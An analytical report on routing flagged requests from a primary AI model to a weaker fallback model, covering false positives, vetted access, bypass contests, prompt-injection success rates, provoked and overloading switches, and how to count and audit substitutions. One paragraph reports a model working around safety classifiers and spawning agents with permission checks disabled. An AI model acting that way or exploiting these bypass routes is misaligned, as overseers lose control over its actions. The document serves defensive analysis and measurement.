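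Their share of the lost usefulness could be even larger. If each of their false positives loses 45% of an answer's value, as in the science benchmark, and each of everyone else's loses 2%, as in the academic one, the professionals lose the equivalent of 2,250 answers and everyone else loses 100, so a group that sends 1% of the requests bears about 96% of the loss. The 10,000 requests and the 50% rate are invented, but frequent false positives and large losses do tend to occur in the same subjects, because Anthropic blocks those in which it considers Fable much stronger than the fallback model.

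Anthropic tells security workers to expect high fallback rates even though Fable can help with routine tasks, and it doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology or drug development. In August 2026, Anthropic offered up to $50,000 in credits for individual scientific projects, but researchers in biology and chemistry could use only Opus-class models. That month, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reported results the company had obtained partly with Mythos models, while its checks kept most outside biologists from doing such work on Fable.

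Reactions to the June launch were also mixed. AI researchers, whose field Anthropic had restricted, were among the angriest critics. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, wrote that Fable 5 beat nearly every public model he had used "by a considerable margin" and didn't dwell on the restrictions (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's definition of a false positive excludes many flags on professional work, but a vaccine researcher whose harmless request is flagged still gets a weaker answer. A low average rate doesn't solve this problem, because the same people get flagged every working day.

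### Verified access for professionals

A check can't always tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker by the request alone, so a developer can find out who is asking. Suppose 1,000 people want help building software exploits, and 50 are criminals. If a vetting process admits 90% of the 950 professionals and 1% of the criminals, 855 professionals get the stronger model, along with 0.5 criminals on average. The share of criminals among those with access falls from 5% to about 0.06%. Fewer of the system's flags are then worth acting on, so it can safely use a looser check for this group. But a criminal who gets in can do more damage than before.

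Anthropic runs two schemes of this kind, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Participants can use a Mythos model with looser checks in their field. The life sciences scheme keeps all other safeguards in place, so a dishonest biologist would not also get help with hacking.

These schemes came later than the restrictions. In August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the Cyber Verification Program offered reduced safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models, so security teams that joined still didn't get the stronger model. Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 to the program on 6 October, almost four months after Fable 5's launch, and introduced three tiers of access for different kinds of security work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The life sciences scheme had enrolled its first participants by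 late August, and in September Anthropic was still planning to open it more widely.

Specialists in the program accept closer monitoring of their activity in return for access without the usual filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). That seems reasonable, because monitoring is the main remaining protection against someone who passed the vetting dishonestly. But it may deter a company that can't let outsiders see its clients' security flaws.

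Vetting also lets AI companies influence who can compete. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that access to models is now a competitive advantage in cybersecurity, alongside talent, data and infrastructure, and that OpenAI has a trusted-access scheme too. An established firm can document its work more easily than a freelancer or a student. In September, Mythos 5.1 was open only to a set of US organisations, so a hospital's security team in another country had to rely on the fallback model even for honest work.

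Verified access is a good reply to the complaint that most flagged requests come from professionals, provided that honest applicants can get it without a long wait. But a person asking whether someone can survive ovarian cancer has no professional credentials and shouldn't need any, so only a more precise check will help them.

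## How the fallback path can be abused

Only vetted users get the stronger model with looser checks, but anyone can use the public version, including people who want to defeat its safeguards. A user may want a dangerous answer. Someone who writes a web page or file that the model reads may want to interfere with another person's session. The primary model could also be an adversary if it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Substitution protects against these adversaries only if the check catches dangerous cases, switching to the fallback model reveals little about the check, the fallback model resists attack, and nobody can trigger a switch at will.

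### Dangerous cases that the check misses

If the check misses a dangerous request, the attacker gets the primary model's full help. This benefits them only to the extent that the primary model is better at the task than the fallback model. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating bypasses that partly reflects this, since one of its four criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The others are how many kinds of attack the bypass works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it.

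Tests before Fable 5's launch suggest that bypasses are rare but possible. Anthropic reported that participants in a public contest made about 100,000 attempts to bypass very similar checks on Opus 4.8. Nobody found a bypass that worked for every kind of task, and only two attempts worked for a single task. But the participants couldn't automate their attempts through the API. The UK government's AI Security Institute got Fable 5 to answer individual hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole attack.

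In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, demonstrate an exploit. In response, Anthropic added a check that it says blocks the technique over 99% of the time.

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every bypass. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the goal is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough for the company to detect them before anyone uses them at scale. It therefore keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days, which helps it find attacks spread over many requests that look harmless individually. Keeping this data reduces confidentiality. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data and logs all human access to it, but some businesses may be unable to let an outside company keep their clients' information.

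A misaligned primary model could try to get its output past the check. Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The count includes only the cases that monitoring caught. Anthropic also regards the model's skill at completing hidden side tasks as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. A developer can limit this risk by running the check outside the primary model's control and applying it to every agent the model starts.

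### What a switch reveals

A visible switch to the fallback model helps an attacker learn what does and doesn't trigger the check, as Anthropic argued in defence of its hidden safeguard. An attacker who plants a document normally can't see the victim's conversation, but could test the document from their own account. If a conversation returns to the primary model after a substitution, that model can read the fallback model's answer and could in principle work out what triggered the check.

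The charge for some refused requests makes this kind of probing more expensive. The example request in Anthropic's developer guide is 412 tokens, which would cost about 0.4 cents at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens. 100,000 such requests would cost $412, which is unlikely to stop a well-funded attacker. Repeating a 100,000-token agent conversation would cost up to a dollar each time, so the charge is a better deterrent against attacks on long tasks.

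Refused requests also count against the account's rate limits, which slows probing whether or not the requests are billed. However, hacking requests refused before any output are free, so billing does not deter probing in an area where attackers have a clear financial motive.

Giving no fallback answer is a stricter defence. Distillation means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. At launch, Anthropic sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8. It now blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning, which could also be used for such training, and provides no fallback answer. That makes sense because Opus 4.8's answers could be useful for training too.

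Developers can trigger refusals by innocently asking for reasoning, for example by including a "reasoning" field in the form that the model fills in. Anthropic warns that the wording can also be in a tool description or in the standing instructions that an application sends with every request. One such line could cause refusals throughout a product until the developer finds it. Anthropic suggests asking instead for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result.

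### Weaknesses of the fallback model

When the check diverts a user to the fallback model, the user can try again against different safeguards, which may be weaker. In an internal Anthropic test, an automated attacker tried to get several models to complete hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 5% of the tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its own safeguards on. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 could usually do, so that failures would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill. For tasks this easy, sending an attacker to Opus 4.8 offers little protection.

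The fallback model may also be easier for a third party to hijack. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, so that the model will follow them as if they came from the user. The victim could lose private data, or an agent could take actions they never authorised. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 also apply to the model underlying Fable 5. The table shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before answering.

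| Setting | Mythos 5, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Mythos 5, with safeguards | Opus 4.8, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.45% | 7.03% | 0.41% | 2.09% |
| Computer use | 0.82% | 7.14% | 0.46% | 5.11% |
| Browser use | 29.7% | 31.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |

With safeguards on, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about 5 times as often as attacks on the primary model in coding, and 11 times as often in computer use. In browser use, attacks succeeded less often on Opus 4.8, although a newer set of safeguards cut the success rate to almost zero for both models. Real attacks should succeed less often than these, because the test attackers had many attempts and could tune their methods to the same or similar scenarios. The computer-use test also had only 14 scenarios. Still, switching to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a coding task probably makes the agent easier to hijack.

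Giving the fallback model its own checks reduces this risk, but it adds computation and false positives, and leaves some requests without an answer from either model. A developer could also withdraw an agent's riskier permissions, such as the ability to send email, when a weaker model takes over, though the task might then stall. Neither measure fully protects against a misaligned primary model, which could leave misleading notes or faulty code for the fallback model to build on.

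### Switches that someone provokes

An attacker's goal may be to trigger the fallback. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers can exploit a safeguard's false positives to block other people's legitimate requests. *RerouteGuard* (2026) found that routers, which choose between language models, are highly vulnerable to manipulation that sends requests to a costlier or weaker model. With a fallback model, the victim usually still gets an answer, but it may be worse, slower and more expensive.

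Someone who writes a document can trigger a switch on Fable because, as Anthropic explains, the checks cover more than the user's message. This wide coverage is necessary because narrower checks would leave an easy route for hidden instructions.

Some users may be switched to the safer model this way without anyone intending it. A security team investigating a break-in has to read the attacker's files, which are the kind of material a hacking check flags. A developer could reduce the problem by recording which source triggered the flag and offering to continue with the primary model without that source. This works if the source is incidental to the task, but not if the user's question is about it.

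### Overload

An attacker could exhaust the fallback model's capacity by provoking many switches at once. Suppose a company sends 1,000 requests a minute, the check normally flags 5% of them, and the company has reserved enough capacity for 100 fallback answers a minute. If planted text raises the share of flagged requests to 30%, 300 requests a minute need the fallback model. It answers 100 and the other 200 are refused, so a fifth of the company's traffic gets no answer. Reserving capacity for every request would prevent this, but most of that capacity would normally sit idle.

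Anthropic uses refusal as the safe outcome here, so the original refusal stands. The API may return the name of a model the developer can try directly, but it never returns the answer the check rejected. Anthropic advises developers to reserve enough capacity for the refusals they expect, and to set an alarm on the gap between refusals and answers from a fallback model. It also advises them to configure the fallback in the code that retries failed requests, because that code handles many of the requests that need a fallback.

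*From Shield to Target* (2026) found that attackers can get past a check by exhausting its computing resources if the system fails open, meaning that it then lets output through unchecked. A system that fails closed refuses instead, so an attacker may be able to interrupt the service but can't use the interruption to obtain a dangerous answer.

Failing closed is the better choice for hacking and biology, where a single missed case could do great harm, but it is worse for a person in crisis. A compromise is to send all unchecked requests to the fallback model while the main check is down, which limits the danger to what that model can do. The fallback model must then have enough capacity for all traffic, and its own check must still be working.

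### What theory can guarantee

*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler version of this problem mathematically. It considers systems where the models already exist and only the deferral rule has to be trained, which resembles adding a fallback to finished models.

In their threat model, an attacker replaces an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, with a slightly different input $x'$. The change must stay within a fixed limit $\gamma$:

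$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \gamma.$$

The attacker tries to change which model or expert gets the input. An untargeted attack sends it to any worse choice, while a targeted attack sends it to one the attacker has chosen. For example, a specialist paid for each case might want the system to refer more cases to them. In a substitution system, someone seeking a dangerous answer would steer inputs to the primary model, and someone trying to degrade the service would steer them to the weaker fallback.

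Montreuil and colleagues' training method, SARD, penalises a deferral rule if its scores change much when the input changes within the limit. They proved a bound for the family of training losses on which SARD builds. Let $\epsilon_0$ be how far the system's own predictive model falls short of the best possible one, and $\epsilon_1$ how far the deferral rule's training loss is above its minimum. Then, under technical assumptions that include a sufficiently flexible family of rules,

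$$\text{worst-case loss} - \text{best achievable worst-case loss} \le \epsilon_0 + C\epsilon_1,$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the training loss. As training brings both errors towards zero, the rule's performance under attack approaches the best that any rule could achieve. This doesn't mean that attacks fail. If a small change can make a dangerous input look exactly like a harmless one, even the best rule will make mistakes.

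Robustness also reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one experiment, Montreuil and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, and three simulated experts. They made one expert weak by assigning it only a few categories.

| Condition | Accuracy with ordinary rule | Accuracy with SARD |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2% | 49.8% |
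| Attack that targets the weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

SARD loses 5.8 points without an attack and gains 32.6 points under an untargeted one. It therefore improves average accuracy only if attackers manipulate more than about 15% of the inputs, or about 10% if they target the weak expert. SARD could still be worth using in a safety system at much lower attack rates, because one successful attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes. Without an attack, it also lost less on other tasks. It was as accurate as the ordinary rule in predicting house prices, and its score for detecting objects in photographs fell only from 44.4 to 43.9.

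### Why the guarantees don't yet cover open-ended text

These guarantees assume that changes that are small by some measure of distance leave the right decision unchanged. This is reasonable for faint noise in an image, but in text, adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, describes a common type of guarantee that covers only noise added to the input's numerical values.

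Some guarantees do apply to text. *AdaptDel* (2025) limits the effect of a given number of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Its classifier judges many copies of a text, each with random parts deleted, and combines the results. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion and the classifier uses the majority verdict. If an attacker changes $r$ words, a copy contains none of the changed words with probability $0.9^r$, so the changes can shift the share of copies flagged by at most $1 - 0.9^r$. If 95% of the copies of the original text are flagged, at least 54% are still flagged after five changes, so the text remains flagged. Six changes could lower the share to 48% and remove the flag.

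An attacker who rewrites a paragraph changes far more than six words. Deleting more words from each copy would raise this limit but leave the classifier less text to classify. *AdaptDel* improves this trade-off by adjusting the deletion rate to each input, but its guarantee is still based on the number of edits, not on how much the meaning changes.

Montreuil and colleagues also assume that the manipulated input affects the deferral rule but not the models' answers. A fallback language model usually reads the same text as the check, so one manipulated document could both cause the switch and mislead the fallback. Their method also needs a known loss for each possible choice on every training example. This is easy to calculate when an image has a correct label, but people may disagree about how harmful or useful a long answer is.

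The guarantee covers one input at a time, but a user can spread a request over a conversation and adapt after each switch to the safer model. Developers can train a deferral rule to withstand small changes to the input, but they still have to test how it handles rewording and long conversations.

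## How to count and report substitutions

The substitution rate is the share of requests, conversations, tasks or users, depending on the stated unit, for which the fallback model answered. Each unit gives a different rate, so users, testers and developers can disagree about how often substitution happens even when they all count correctly.

### One system, several rates

Suppose a check flags each request with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the fallback model answers every flagged request. In conversations of $n$ requests, the share with at least one substitution is

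$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 20, this is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%. A user who has ten such conversations in a month sends 200 requests and has an 87% chance of at least one substitution. The same system therefore has a rate of 1% per request, 18% per conversation and 87% per user per month.

Real flags tend to cluster, because a conversation that starts with virology usually stays on virology. Suppose each conversation has 20 requests, 2% of conversations are about biology, and the check flags half of the requests in those and none elsewhere. The rate per request is still 1%, but only 2% of conversations contain a substitution. At the same rate per request, the share of conversations with a substitution could be as low as 1%, if the check flags every request in a few of them, or as high as 20%, if no conversation has more than one flag. Converting one rate into the other requires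 knowing how much the flags cluster.

Flags can be strongly clustered by organisation. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes expected rates of 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations for Anthropic's hidden safeguard on AI development. If flags were independent, an organisation that sent 10,000 queries would have a 95% chance of triggering at least one, so Anthropic must have expected nearly all the flags to come from a few organisations.

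Because of sticky routing, the number of flags can also differ from the number of answers that the fallback model gives. Suppose every flag moves the rest of its conversation to the fallback model, in 1,000 conversations of 20 requests each, with a 1% chance of a flag on every request that reaches the primary model:

| What to count | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that the check flagged | 182 of 20,000 | 0.9% |
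| Requests that the fallback model answered | 1,973 of 20,000 | 9.9% |
| Conversations with any substitution | 182 of 1,000 | 18.2% |

A developer could truthfully publish any of these numbers. An engineer can use the flag rate to see how often the check fires, but users get the fallback model's answers eleven times as often.

Some flagged requests get no substitute answer because the fallback model also refuses. In *Permission Denied*, Opus 4.8 served every request in the trials of one protein design task, but it refused the same content, so the trials still ended in refusal. Seven of Fable 5's 801 trials ended in a refusal. If a report combines flags, substitutions and refusals in one figure, readers can't tell whether users got a weaker answer or none.

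### Why the published figures for Fable 5 differ

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured a higher substitution rate on the ten benchmarks in its Intelligence Index than Anthropic's launch figure. Coding agents had much higher rates still.

| Source | Unit | Share involving the fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all subjects | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, ten benchmarks | Tasks | About 8% |
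| Anthropic, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Trials | 20.9% |
| *Permission Denied*, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Trials | 27.6% |
| *Permission Denied*, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Requests | 29.9% |
| *Permission Denied*, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Trials that Opus 4.8 served alone | 12.9% |

Most of the spread probably comes from differences in the mix of tasks. Suppose the check flags 40% of tasks in security and biology and 1% of all others. If 5% of a product's sessions concern those two subjects, about 3% of sessions involve a fallback. On a benchmark where half the tasks concern them, the same check produces a rate of 20.5%. Artificial Analysis found that most of its fallbacks came from science questions, with rates of 9% on both Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience, its own test of knowledge and hallucination. The 48.6% rate on consumer health questions fits this pattern.

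The substitution rate also depends on the unit counted. A session can be a single question or an afternoon's work, while a Terminal-Bench trial is one attempt at a programming task that may take dozens of requests. A long trial gives the check more chances to trigger, so the rate per trial should be higher than the rate per short chat, even if both cover the same subjects.

The last three rows of the table describe the same 801 trials, in which Fable 5 attempted each of 89 tasks three times under each of three security settings. About 221 trials contained at least one answer from Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 gave all the answers in about 103 of those, and the two models shared the other 118. Calling all 221 "fallback trials" is correct but groups trials in which Fable 5 gave none of the answers with trials in which it gave nearly all of them.

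Trials with a fallback were longer than the others, which is why the share of requests (29.9%) is higher than the share of trials (27.6%) even though Fable 5 also answered some of the requests in the shared trials. Trials with a fallback must have contained at least 12% more requests on average, and about 1.8 times as many if Opus 4.8 answered half the requests in the shared trials. Harder tasks may both take longer and trigger the check more often, or the handover itself may add steps. The totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

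*Permission Denied* found fallbacks in 27.6% of trials and Anthropic in 20.9%, a difference that is harder to explain because both used the same 89 tasks. The gap of 6.7 points is more than twice its standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The stricter security settings probably aren't the cause either. Across all the models in the study, providers' safety systems intervened in 28 trials with no restrictions and 29 under the strictest setting, although they intervened in 41 under the middle one.

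Two other differences seem more important. Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent, whereas *Permission Denied* used Claude Code, and the agent program can affect how often the checks trigger, as it did in LatchBio's tests. Anthropic's figure also comes from June, while *Permission Denied* pinned some of its software versions in mid-July, so its runs probably came after Anthropic added the stricter cyber check to Fable 5.

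These figures don't contradict each other, but they aren't interchangeable. A company that wants to know how often its own product would use the fallback model has to measure that on its own traffic.

### Three ways to score a benchmark

A tester who runs Fable with its fallback on has to decide who gets credit for the fallback model's correct answers. Let $s$ be the share of tasks with a substitution, $a$ the success rate on the other tasks and $b$ the success rate on the substituted ones. The blended score credits the system with every solved task:

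$$B = (1-s)\,a + s\,b.$$

The tester can instead count every substitution as a failure, which gives

$$F = (1-s)\,a.$$

The third option is to split the results and report $a$ and $b$ separately.

| Score | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Blended, $B$ | What people get with the fallback on | Which model did the work |
| Substitutions as failures, $F$ | What the primary model delivers by itself with its checks on | The value of the fallback model's answers |
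| Split, $a$ and $b$ | How often tasks succeed with and without a substitution | Whether the two groups of tasks were equally hard |

No version shows how capable the primary model would be without its checks.

How substitutions are counted matters most on tests with many questions on flagged subjects. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a blended score of 93.18%. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56% and moved the model from second place to 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. On the overall Vals Index, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

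The two scores together show that Fable 5 is not bad at science, though a reader who saw only the 55.56% might think so. Fable 5 answered 55.6% of the questions correctly without help, and the fallback model answered another 37.6% correctly, so the fallback model must have handled between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions. Fable 5's success rate on the questions it answered alone was therefore between 89% and 100%, and the fallback model's rate on the others was between 85% and 100%.

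Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond. If Fable 5 did equally well on the questions it answered alone, about 41% of the questions went to Opus 4.8, which got about 92% of them right. Even with that many substitutions, the blended score was less than a point below that of Mythos 5, well within Vals AI's standard error of 1.94 points.

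The blended score is the useful one for a student who uses Claude's app with automatic switching on. A company that calls Fable through the API without enabling a fallback should expect a score closer to 55.56%, because its users would get no answer to the flagged questions.

Counting fallback answers in a model's score could change which model appears better. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a blended score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, which answered 9% of the questions as the fallback. If Opus 4.8 answered those at its usual rate of just under 46%, Fable 5 earned about 49 points alone and would still lead, but if Opus 4.8 got them all right, Fable 5 earned only 44 and would fall behind. Publishing the number of correct fallback answers would show whether Fable 5 leads without them.

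Split scores need the most care, because the check decides which tasks go into which group. On Agents' Last Exam, for example, the pass rates were 22.8% for the tasks Fable 5 did unaided, 17.6% for the diverted tasks and 22.0% overall.

Another model's results can show whether the diverted tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone and 24.0% on all tasks, so the diverted tasks were probably no harder for GPT-5.5 than the rest. This makes it more likely that the change of model, rather than harder tasks, explains the lower pass rate. But version 1.1 of the benchmark has only 122 reference tasks, and with about that many, a difference of 5 points between two groups could easily be chance.

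The published figures also don't fit together. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. With that share, the overall pass rate should be

$$0.65 \times 22.8 + 0.35 \times 17.6 = 21.0\%,$$

but the reported rate is 22.0%, which would require a share of only about 15%. Rounding can't explain the gap. The evaluators may have counted refusals in one unit and pass rates in another, or given some tasks more weight. Publishing the number of tasks in each group would have let readers find out.

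Long tasks are harder to classify because one fallback answer among a hundred is enough to make the whole task count as substituted. On several of LatchBio's benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, so tasks that both models worked on are likely to be common in scientific work. A tester can report these shared tasks separately instead of crediting them to either model. For the *Permission Denied* trials, the split would be 72.4% Fable 5 alone, 14.7% shared and 12.9% Opus 4.8 alone.

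### Checking which model answered

Split scores depend on knowing which model wrote each answer, and asking the chatbot is a poor way to find out. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about their identity. The models typically named their family or developer but rarely gave reliable details such as their size. When a hidden instruction told three of them to claim to be Meta's Llama, their answers became a much less accurate guide to the real model.

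The API's response fields are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, they include the model's name, the handover markers and a usage record for each model. To find the substitution rate per request, a tester should count the responses that name the fallback model, not the markers. If a check flags the sixth of 20 requests in a conversation and sticky routing keeps the rest on the fallback model, that model answers 15 requests, but only one response has a marker. Counting markers would give a rate of 5% instead of 75%.

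Evaluation software can do this counting automatically. *Fallbacks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how the institute's testing tool, Inspect, handles Claude's substitutions. For each answer, Inspect records the requested model, the model that produced it and the chain of handovers. It also counts the fallbacks for each test item, so a tester can filter the results and compute all three kinds of score from one run.

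The handover chain also shows whether a substitution came from a new flag or from an earlier one in the same conversation. Inspect records an empty chain when sticky routing sends a request straight to the fallback model because of an earlier flag, so a substitution with a non-empty chain came from a new flag.

Inspect's records have several limits:

- **Access route:** The fallback option works only through Anthropic's own API. Inspect ignores it, with a warning, when the tester uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or submits requests in batches.
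- **Refusals:** If no model answers, the item usually scores zero, exactly like a wrong answer. A tester can set Inspect to raise an error on refusals instead.
- **Other models in the test:** The total for each item includes fallbacks by any model involved, even one that only grades the answers. A tester has to check which model the request was originally for.
- **Categories:** According to UK AISI, the API doesn't report which policy area caused a flag if a fallback model then answers.

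The last limit makes it hard for outsiders to measure substitution rates by subject. However, Anthropic's developer guide describes a handover marker that includes the policy area, so the API may have changed since one of the two documents was written. If the category is missing, a tester can run the same items with the fallback off, since refusals include a category, and then send the refused items to the fallback model separately.

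These records are enough to catch a tester's mistakes, but they all come from the provider, so they can't show whether the provider reported the wrong model.

### Statistical tests for undisclosed substitution

Some tests use the answers instead of the provider's records. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from an API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Both continue the same 25 Wikipedia passages, about ten times each, and the test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where they have the same token. For example, "The bank was founded in" and "The bank was created in" match in four of five words.

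Write $k(y,y')$ for that similarity, $P$ for the trusted copy and $Q$ for the API. The test statistic estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k(y,y')],$$

where each term is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt from the sources shown. If both sources serve the same model, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If answers resemble others from their own source more than answers from the other source, the result is positive. To judge whether a positive result could be chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and see how often a shuffled result is at least as large.

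In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included compressing the model and adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served something different from Meta's published version. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A positive result doesn't prove that another model answered, since compression or a software error can also change the answers.

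Cai and colleagues showed that a provider can defeat such tests by substituting only some of the time. They mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from a compressed copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. A different model should be easier to detect, because a compressed copy is very similar to the original. But a provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

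Newer methods try to measure partial substitution. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random numbers and strings, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. Suppose 5% of the advertised model's replies look untypical of it, compared with 65% of the substitute's. If 23% of the replies from a service look untypical, the estimated share of substituted requests is

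$$\frac{0.23-0.05}{0.65-0.05} = 30\%.$$

In tests on commercial models, the method detected substitution 85% of the time on average when 30% of answers came from a substitute, and it raised false alarms in 1.7% of cases. Those results cover only pairs of models that the method could tell apart well enough. When samples from the substitute were already available, the method estimated the share of substituted answers to within 4 percentage points.

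Safety substitution is harder to detect because it depends on what the user asks. A request for random digits or for the next sentence of an encyclopedia article is unlikely to trigger a biology check, so a service could send every biology question to a weaker model and still pass both tests.

An auditor therefore needs prompts on the subjects that a check is likely to flag. *API-TAIL* (2026) works with ordinary prompts and needs only one answer to each, which makes it easier to cover many subjects. It measures how likely the advertised model is to write each answer, so the auditor needs a copy of that model or its probabilities. That works for open models but not for Fable, whose weights are private. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests each prompt separately and combines the results, because evidence of substitution may come from only a few prompts. That should suit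 a check that reacts only to certain subjects.

An auditor could adapt Gao and colleagues' method to Fable by using the suspected fallback model as the reference. The auditor would send the same biology questions to Fable and to Opus 5, many times each. If Opus 5 answered all the questions sent to Fable, the two sets of answers should be statistically indistinguishable. The auditor would also have to show that the test can tell the models apart on harmless questions, because otherwise a match would be weak evidence of substitution. The test wouldn't detect a safeguard that weakens the primary model without switching to another, as Anthropic's original safeguard for AI development did.

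Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most reliable solution. A special area of the chip certifies which software and model weights processed a request, so users have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced the text processed per second by less than 3%. For a system with a fallback, the certificate would have to cover both models and the rule for choosing between them. The provider also has to adopt the hardware, and a provider that wants to hide substitutions has no reason to do so.

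### A minimum report

A published rate is useful only if readers can tell what it counts and whether it applies to them. The table lists eight items that a developer or tester should publish. Some are existing practices or recommendations, and others are inferences from the examples above.

| Item | What to publish | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The share of tasks or conversations with any substitution, the share of requests that the fallback model answered, and separate counts of flags and refusals | *Permission Denied* publishes both shares; the separate counts are an inference |
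| Traffic | The subjects, the kind of users and the agent program | Inference |
| Date and version | The dates of the runs and the versions of both models and the check | Cai and colleagues ask providers for exact model versions; the rest is an inference |
| Rate by category | A separate rate for each policy area | Inference |
| False positives | The estimated share of flags that fell on harmless requests, with a definition of "harmless" | Inference |
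| Answer quality | Both models' results on the same flagged cases | Inference |
| Split scores | The blended score, the score with substitutions as failures, and the number of tasks in each group | Vals AI publishes both scores and, for some tests, the number of assisted tasks; the evaluators of Agents' Last Exam split the results |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for every rate and score | Vals AI publishes standard errors with its scores; extending them to rates is an inference |

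A substitution rate needs a date because a developer can change the check without changing the model's name. Mercor measured a drop of more than 10 points on its software benchmark between two releases both called Fable 5. Anthropic's biology update in August then cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, so a rate measured in June is a poor estimate of the rate in September.

To estimate false positives, a developer can have reviewers label a random sample of flagged cases. If they judge 190 of 200 to be harmless, the true share is probably between 91% and 97%. The developer should also say what the percentage is a share of. In the earlier example with a million requests, 99% of flagged requests were harmless, but the check flagged only 1% of harmless requests. A developer could report either number as "the false positive rate". A biologist can't tell from Anthropic's list of the categories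 with the lowest rates how often to expect a mistaken flag.

Margins of error should account for repeated attempts at the same task. If the 801 trials in *Permission Denied* were independent, the true share of trials with a fallback would be between about 24% and 31%. But the trials cover only 89 tasks, and a task's subject strongly affects whether the check fires. If every attempt at a task had the same outcome, the study would have only 89 independent observations, and the range for similar tasks would be about 18% to 37%. The right margin is between these two, and a tester can estimate it by resampling whole tasks instead of single trials.

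Outside testers can report most of these items for their own benchmarks. They can't describe a developer's real traffic, and they can't compare both models on the flagged cases because the check blocks the primary model's answers. Anthropic has its traffic logs and the Mythos models, so it could publish both the traffic description and the comparison without giving anyone else access to the unrestricted model.
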